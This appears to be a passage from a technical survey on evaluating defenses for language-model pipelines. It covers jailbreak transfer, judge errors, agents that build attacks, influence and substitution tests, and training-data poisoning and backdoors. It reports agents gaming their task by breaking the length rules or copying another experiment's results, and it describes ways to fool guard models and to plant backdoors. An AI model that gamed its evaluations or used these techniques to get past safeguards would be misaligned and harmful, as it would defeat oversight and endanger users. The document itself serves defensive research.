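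Saved attacks worked much less well on models other than the one they were written for. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 series of inputs that had previously succeeded. The attacks succeeded again in 67% of trials against the original model, but in only 12% against the other two models. A developer who tests a new model with attacks collected from an older one could easily mistake this drop for an improvement in security.

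An average over scenarios can also hide a serious weakness. In a larger follow-up with 60 contests per model, Opus 4.6 revealed a secret from its session in 38 contests, GPT-5.4 in 14 and Gemini in 12. In the scenario about accepting a paper, the attacker succeeded 47 times against Gemini, once against GPT-5.4 and never against Opus. Jain and colleagues chose these scenarios because the first results looked unusual, but the contrast persisted in the new data. The tests did not involve real tools, and the attacking models may have refused to try some strategies a person would use.

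### When the judge gives the wrong score

Evaluations of language models usually use another model, the judge, to read the target model's response and decide whether each attack succeeded. The attacker can indirectly influence the judge too, because the response depends on the attacker's prompt.

Let s be the true attack success rate, b the share of real successes that the judge misses, and a the share of failures that it counts as successes. The measured rate is

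s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a.

A judge might catch most ordinary harmful responses but miss many that the attacker has disguised. If an attack succeeds 50% of the time, and the judge misses 80% of the successes and wrongly counts 2% of the failures as successes, the measured success rate is only 11%. Rando and colleagues warn that a strong attack can look weak in this way because it also fools the judge. Text that makes a guard model accept a harmful response, like the prefix in PRP, could also make a judge label the response harmless.

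They describe an even worse problem when the defense and the evaluation use the same judge. If a defense blocks every response that the judge would classify as harmful, the attack's measured success rate is zero, however many harmful responses the judge misses. A defense whose filter is only similar to the judge gets part of the same unfair advantage.

Judges can also make a defense look too weak. Rando and colleagues note that many judges count any response that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if its content is harmless. A long search makes such errors more likely to matter. If a judge wrongly reports success 1% of the time, and its errors are independent, a search with 800 attempts will almost certainly produce at least one false success. Because the search keeps whatever scores well, it may then build on attempts that trigger the judge's error instead of ones that break the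 defense.

When Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ, the defense that trains a model to ignore instructions in its data, their attacking model had to make the target print a chosen phrase. Its score depended on how likely the target was to print that phrase. The attacking model learned to repeat the phrase many times in its own text, which made the target likely to continue the pattern. The repetition earned a high score but gave no meaningful evidence about the defense, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their reported attacks by hand.

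Replacing the judge with fixed rules removes only some of these problems. The checks in *Adaptive Adversaries* are ordinary code, so an attacker can't sway them with persuasive text. But some could miss a secret that the defending model revealed while refusing a request. Others could count it as a failure when the model approved a program it had already repaired.

### Attacks that AI systems build themselves

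If strong evaluations require a new attack for each defense, they require a lot of expert time. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", arguing that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that happens to stop it. They also compared their results with those of AutoAttack, then the best automated tool for images. On two of the four defenses that both had tested, their own attacks succeeded completely, while AutoAttack succeeded only partly.

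That argument applies most clearly to a fixed attack program. An AI agent that reads a defense's code and writes a new attack for it comes closer to what Tramèr and colleagues did by hand. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of image defenses from published research and 24 simplified versions from a course on evaluating robustness. The agent received the code and 1,000 images, and succeeded if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

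The agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet defeated 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 54% and 21%. A test that used only the exercises would have greatly overstated how well both models do against real implementations, and ranked them in the wrong order.

Working in four stages, the agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defenses to run in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, made a single-step attack work on 13, and made a full attack work on 11. Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming, and no model defeated any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of a software library. But when a defense had misleading gradients, the agent never found the right solution. Although it could carry out a standard attack, it could not work out why one was failing, a skill needed to use the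 warning signs.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and AI systems have become much more capable since. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that invent attack algorithms instead of individual attacks. An agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, received a library of more than 30 existing methods for finding attack suffixes. In each of about 100 rounds, it proposed a new method, wrote the code, tested it and used the result to plan the next version.

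One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a guard model from OpenAI with public weights. The best existing method made it accept 48% of harmful requests about weapons, while the agent's best method reached 80%. Another target was Meta-SecAlign, the model trained to ignore injected instructions. The agent developed its methods on three unrelated models by trying to make them output random tokens. One of these methods then made the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign print a chosen word in all 50 test cases. The best earlier method succeeded in 82% of cases after an automated search for its best settings.

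Most of the progress came from combining and adjusting known ideas, and the agents did much worse without the library. This doesn't make the results less useful for evaluation, since Tramèr and colleagues had also needed only known techniques. But the agents' task was narrower. They had full access to each model's gradients and a clear number to minimise, and they did not have to work out which component of an unfamiliar pipeline to attack or whether its loss was consistent.

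The agents also looked for ways around the task. After running out of real improvements, one made its attack suffixes longer than the rules allowed and searched for random starting values that happened to score well. This improved its score during development but not on new test cases. Another agent, based on GPT-5.5, noticed a second experiment running on the same computers and tried to build on that experiment's solutions. An automated evaluation therefore needs test cases that the agent has never seen and someone to check how the agent got its results.

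*Claudini* argues that every new defense should at least have to withstand attacks developed by agents. Similar tools now exist for attacks that need no gradients. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent rewrites a whole program for generating jailbreaks and keeps each change only if the program's score improves. Three judges contribute to that score, but using several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

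*AutoDojo* (2026) tests ten defenses against prompt injection with an automated attack that uses a language model to improve each injection over a small number of queries. The attack succeeds more often when the user's request is vague. Some defenses still give protection, especially those that restrict the whole system instead of relying on prompts or filters. This fits the results for agents that plan before reading untrusted data, but withstanding a few queries is weaker evidence than withstanding the longer searches that defeated the other defenses.

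## Testing each independence assumption in a pipeline

When an attack on a whole pipeline fails, the result does not show which component stopped it or which assumption that component depends on. To find out, an evaluator needs a testable claim about each component. "The attacker cannot affect this part" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which attacker or what effect.

Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld, in *Unifying Facets of Information Integrity*, distinguish two kinds of integrity that help make such claims precise. The first requires trusted output to be independent of untrusted input, as in "The random seed has the same distribution whatever the user types." The second requires some property to hold whatever the input is, as in "The recipient of a payment always comes from the user's request." This property can hold for an agent that attackers influence in many other ways.

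### Listing the components

The assistant in this example is invented, and the numbers below are illustrative. A paraphraser rewrites the user's prompt, and an input filter blocks the paraphrase if it looks harmful. Otherwise, the target model answers the paraphrase, and a response guard checks the answer without seeing the prompt. The attacker is a user attempting a jailbreak. The developer claims that the attacker never writes anything the target model or the guard reads.

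The inventory lists what each component works from, whether the attacker can write, influence, predict or observe its output, and what enforces the answers.

| Component | Works from | Write | Influence | Predict | Observe | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Operating system | No | No | No | No | Code draws it after the prompt arrives |
| Paraphraser | Prompt, seed | No | Yes | Partly | No | Code prevents writing; nothing limits influence |
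| Input filter | Paraphrase | No | Yes | Partly | Yes, from refusals | Code prevents writing; nothing limits influence |
| Target model | Paraphrase | No | Yes | Partly | Yes, if the answer gets through | Safety training discourages harmful answers |
| Response guard | Answer | No | Yes | Partly | Yes, from refusals | Code prevents writing; nothing limits influence |

The developer's claim is true, but it covers only the "write" column. The last column matters because a "no" is only as reliable as whatever enforces it. Code that draws the seed after the prompt arrives works the same way for every prompt, whereas an attacker can search for a prompt on which safety training fails.

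### The influence test

In the influence test, the evaluator changes only the attacker's input and measures how a component's output changes. Many components are random, so the evaluator has to run each input many times and compare the distributions of outputs.

One way to test an independence assumption is with a guessing game. A program flips a coin to choose between inputs x and x′, and a classifier that sees only the component's output guesses which input was chosen. Accuracy above 50% shows that the input influences the output. For example, if a filter accepts x 90% of the time and x′ 10% of the time, guessing x when it accepts and x′ when it rejects is right 90% of the time.

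Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, measure this kind of influence in bits. They define contamination as the information that someone who sees the trusted inputs and outputs learns about the untrusted inputs. On average this is

C = I(U; Z | T),

where U is the untrusted input, Z is the trusted output and T is the trusted input. I is the mutual information, which is zero if Z reveals nothing about U once T is known. In the filter example, C is about 0.53 bits.

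Conditioning on T can change the answer completely. One of their examples compares the attacker's bit with a random trusted bit, much like the earlier example of a secret bit. The contamination is one bit, but an influence test that draws a new trusted bit for every run would find no influence. The evaluator should therefore run the test both with fresh randomness, as a real attacker would face, and with secrets and randomness held fixed, to see whether the output depends on the attacker's input at all.

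Clarkson and Schneider also describe a simpler measure by Newsome, McCamant and Song, the logarithm of the number of outputs an attacker can cause. If a step can return only ten codes, an attacker has at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of influence over its output. *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization* (2025) uses this measure to help rank software bugs. It reports that programs that count the possible outputs exactly may fail even on trivial examples, so the figure is often an estimate.

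Neither measure indicates how dangerous the influence is. A paraphraser may pass on hundreds of bits of harmless meaning, while an attacker may need to influence only a guard's verdict, which carries at most one bit.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested this difference between influence and harm in *Influence Is Not Authority*. Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to Alice. The payment is the same whether the agent finds Alice's account number in the request or looks it up with a tool. The researchers built 24 matched cases like this and scored them with a signal modelled on *CausalArmor* (2026), a defense that removes each piece of the input in turn to measure how much that piece supports the agent's next action. Moving the required value from the request to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases. On average, this harmless move shifted the score more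 than changing the action to an unauthorised one, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice.

The problem can carry over to decisions about what to block. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes a defense that looks for tool calls that are driven by outside data more than the user's task warrants. In tests by Ahad and colleagues, it blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of matched unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. An influence test can show that a claim of independence is false, but someone still has to decide which influence is acceptable.

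Finding no influence is weak evidence of independence unless something enforces that independence. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. The evaluator should therefore search for inputs that change the output instead of sampling inputs at random.

### The substitution test

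The substitution test gives the attacker direct control of one component's output and leaves the rest of the pipeline unchanged. If attacks then succeed much more often, the defense depends heavily on that component. If they don't, other components are stopping the attack.

A substitution test, in which the attacker chooses a component's output, has the same effect on a filter as switching it off, because the attacker would always choose "accept". The effects differ for a component that supplies information. An assistant with its document database switched off answers from memory, but in a substitution test it receives documents written by the attacker.

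The attacker should choose only from outputs that the component could produce for some input. With image quilting, for example, the attacker could choose any arrangement of patches from the clean bank that still resembles the original picture. If the attacker could supply a completely different picture, every attack would succeed, so the test would reveal nothing about the defense.

Testing one component at a time can miss a weakness when components back each other up. If two guards each stop nearly every attack, letting the attacker control one guard's verdict changes little because the other still blocks most attacks, but letting the attacker control both verdicts would defeat the defense. When every single substitution has little effect, the evaluator should try pairs.

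### The end-to-end test

In the end-to-end test, the attacker controls only what a real attacker could submit and has to get past the complete pipeline. The attacker should have the same query and computing limits as in the substitution tests. Otherwise, the results might differ only because the limits did.

The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues is mainly meant to make this test trustworthy. They advise researchers to attack the full defense and to confirm that the same attack works on a similar model without the defense. They also recommend ablation studies, which remove components in different combinations, and say that researchers who combine several techniques should explain why the combination helps.

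Carlini and colleagues also recommend counting an image as defeated if any of the attacks defeats it. Suppose one attack succeeds on half of 100 images and a different attack succeeds on the other half. Reporting either attack alone gives a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every image.

They warn against following the list mechanically, because a useless defense could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defenses known in 2019 did not. The list concentrates on the strength of the attack, so an inventory complements it by recording what each component is supposed to contribute and why the developer expects that contribution to hold.

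### Reading the three results together

| Influence on the component | Success with control of it | End-to-end success | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None found, and code enforces this | High | Low | The defense depends on the component, with good reason |
| None found, but nothing enforces this | High | Low | The defense depends on an unproven assumption |
| Found | High | Low | The defense depends on the component being hard to steer |
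| Found or not | Low | Low | Other components are stopping the attack |
| Found or not | High | High | The defense fails |
| Found or not | Low | High | The search in the substitution test was too weak |

The last row follows from the design of the tests. An attacker who controls a component's output can always choose what the component would have produced anyway, so the extra control cannot reduce the best possible success rate. If the measured rate falls, the search missed some attacks.

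The third row describes most of the purifiers, paraphrasers and guard models that researchers have defeated. When a component fits that row, the evaluator should focus the next attack on steering it.

### The tests on the invented assistant

The hypothetical developer first tries published jailbreaks on 200 harmful requests, and 2% succeed. An evaluator then runs an adaptive search with 500 queries per request. This search succeeds on 90% of the requests when no defense is in place.

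In the influence test, every component except the random seed responds to the attacker's wording. The filter accepts the same harmful request between 4% and 97% of the time, depending on how the attacker phrases it. The guard accepts between 1% and 55% of the harmful answers, depending on the format the attacker requests. These results disprove independence but do not show which component matters most.

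The evaluator answers that question with the next tests, then repeats most of them using a search designed to produce answers that the guard accepts.

| What the attacker controls | First search | Search aimed at the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only (end-to-end) | 6% | 38% |
| Prompt and paraphrase | 9% | 41% |
| Prompt and filter's verdict | 8% | 40% |
| Prompt and guard's verdict | 71% | – |

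In the first round, letting the attacker control the paraphrase or the filter's verdict raises the success rate by only two or three percentage points, which could be chance with 200 requests. Letting the attacker control the guard's verdict raises it from 6% to 71%. The end-to-end success rate is therefore low mostly because of the guard.

The evaluator also lets the attacker write the target model's answer directly, as long as the answer contains the harmful information. The guard accepts such an answer for 60% of the requests, so carefully chosen text can fool it. The guard had looked strong because the first search rarely got the target model to produce that text. The second search tries to make the target model produce it, and raises end-to-end success to 38% with the same 500 queries per request.

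The paraphraser and filter reduce attack success from 90% to 71% when the guard fails, but they add very little while it is working. If the paraphraser also makes ordinary answers noticeably worse, the developer might do better to remove it and work on the guard.

### Training data, databases and weights

An attacker cannot change a model's training data by typing a prompt into the finished system. Carlini and colleagues exclude altered weights and backdoored models from the scope of defenses against adversarial examples, which is reasonable for that problem. But a pipeline still depends on the assumption that nobody tampered with these components earlier, so they belong in the inventory.

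A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Adding more clean data therefore did not dilute the attack, contrary to what researchers had assumed. However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the team did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

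Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) tested whether a more dangerous behaviour would survive that later training. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which could occur in a user's own request. For 92.7% of test prompts with such a path, the 4-billion-parameter model produced a command to download and run the attacker's script at least once in 32 attempts. The rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, which has 600 million parameters. A rare string of symbols planted in text the agent reads was a much less effective trigger, with a rate of 10.5% for the largest model.

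The main experiment used about 100 million poisoned tokens, over 200 times as many as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained. When Hu and colleagues cut the poisoned share to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the largest model still sometimes showed the behaviour.

Ordinary tests of the finished model did not reveal the backdoor. After the initial training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. To test the influence of training data, developers have to compare models trained with and without the suspect data, as this study did, and few could afford to do that for their largest models.

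An attacker also has to get the text into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment posted on a random web page would end up there:

P(page has comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. Poisoned advertisements did not get through at all, because the text that crawlers extract does not include them. An inventory should record that text extraction blocks advertisements, while filtering only makes comments less likely to get through.

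Filters may also check the wrong property. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined a tool that generates deliberately faulty code to spoil training data. A standard filtering process kept 93.6% of this code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code, because it checked the code's format and not its correctness. This test assumed that the faulty code had already reached public repositories.

Many assistants look up documents in a reference database before answering, and an attacker may be able to add documents to it. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) points out that filtering defenses rest on the assumption that poisoned text can be found and removed before it influences the answer. It describes an attack called Confundo, in which the attacker trains a model to write passages that still work after the system has reranked and paraphrased them.

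A defense can also cause new errors. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared answers to the same questions with clean and poisoned documents, each with and without a defense. The defenses prevented some attacks but also led to the attacker's chosen answer in cases where it had not appeared without them. A single attack success rate doesn't show these new failures separately. If a defense prevents 20 attacks and introduces five new failures, the rate shows only a net improvement of 15.

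A digital signature can enforce part of the claim that attackers cannot influence the weights. It can show that nobody has changed the file since the developer signed it, but a model that learned a backdoor in training would also pass this check.

### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation should let readers see what the defense assumes and how they could prove it wrong. For the invented assistant, the most important entries might be:

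| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Users can rarely get the target model to give a harmful answer that the guard accepts |
| Enforcement | None beyond the training of both models |
| Attacker's knowledge and feedback | Knows the design but not the weights; sees answers and refusals, but no scores |
| Budget and result | 500 queries for each of 200 requests; 38% succeeded |
| Cost to ordinary users | Guard refuses 0.5% of harmless requests; paraphraser lowers average answer quality from 8.1 to 7.6 out of 10 |
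| Refuting test | A search within this budget that succeeds on clearly more than 38% of similar requests |

Clarkson and Schneider's idea of suppression, the loss of information about the correct output, helps to explain the harm to ordinary users. Adding random noise to a trusted value causes suppression without contamination, while attaching an attacker's text to an intact value causes only contamination. A paraphraser can cause both at once, losing details of an honest question while passing on an attacker's request. Measuring only what happens to attacks would miss the lost details.

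Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to release their code and trained models, with a simple way to run the whole defense. This saves other evaluators from having to rebuild it. When Athalye and colleagues tested the image defenses of 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

### Whether full access is a fair test

The substitution test is meant to find the components that matter. The 71% for the invented assistant is therefore not an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. Developers may object that these tests give attackers unrealistic power, since no ordinary user can set a guard's verdict and few have a commercial model's weights. This objection applies to the substitution test only if someone presents its result as a prediction.

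The objection is stronger against end-to-end tests with full access. Carlini and colleagues accept that the right test depends on its purpose. Someone protecting a spam filter from senders who cannot see the model needs a different evaluation from someone measuring the worst-case errors of a self-driving car. But they note that robustness to an attacker with full knowledge implies robustness to one with less, and not the reverse.

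Results for attackers with limited access are useful if the report states the limits. McKenzie and colleagues gave separate success rates for attacks with and without feedback about which layer had blocked each attempt. A developer who hides that feedback can use both figures, but someone who saw only the lower rate, for attacks without feedback, might not realise how much depends on hiding it. Stating the limits also protects defenders from unfair criticism. If a defense claims to resist only changes up to a certain size, Carlini and colleagues do not count a larger change as breaking it, though they still consider such results worth publishing.
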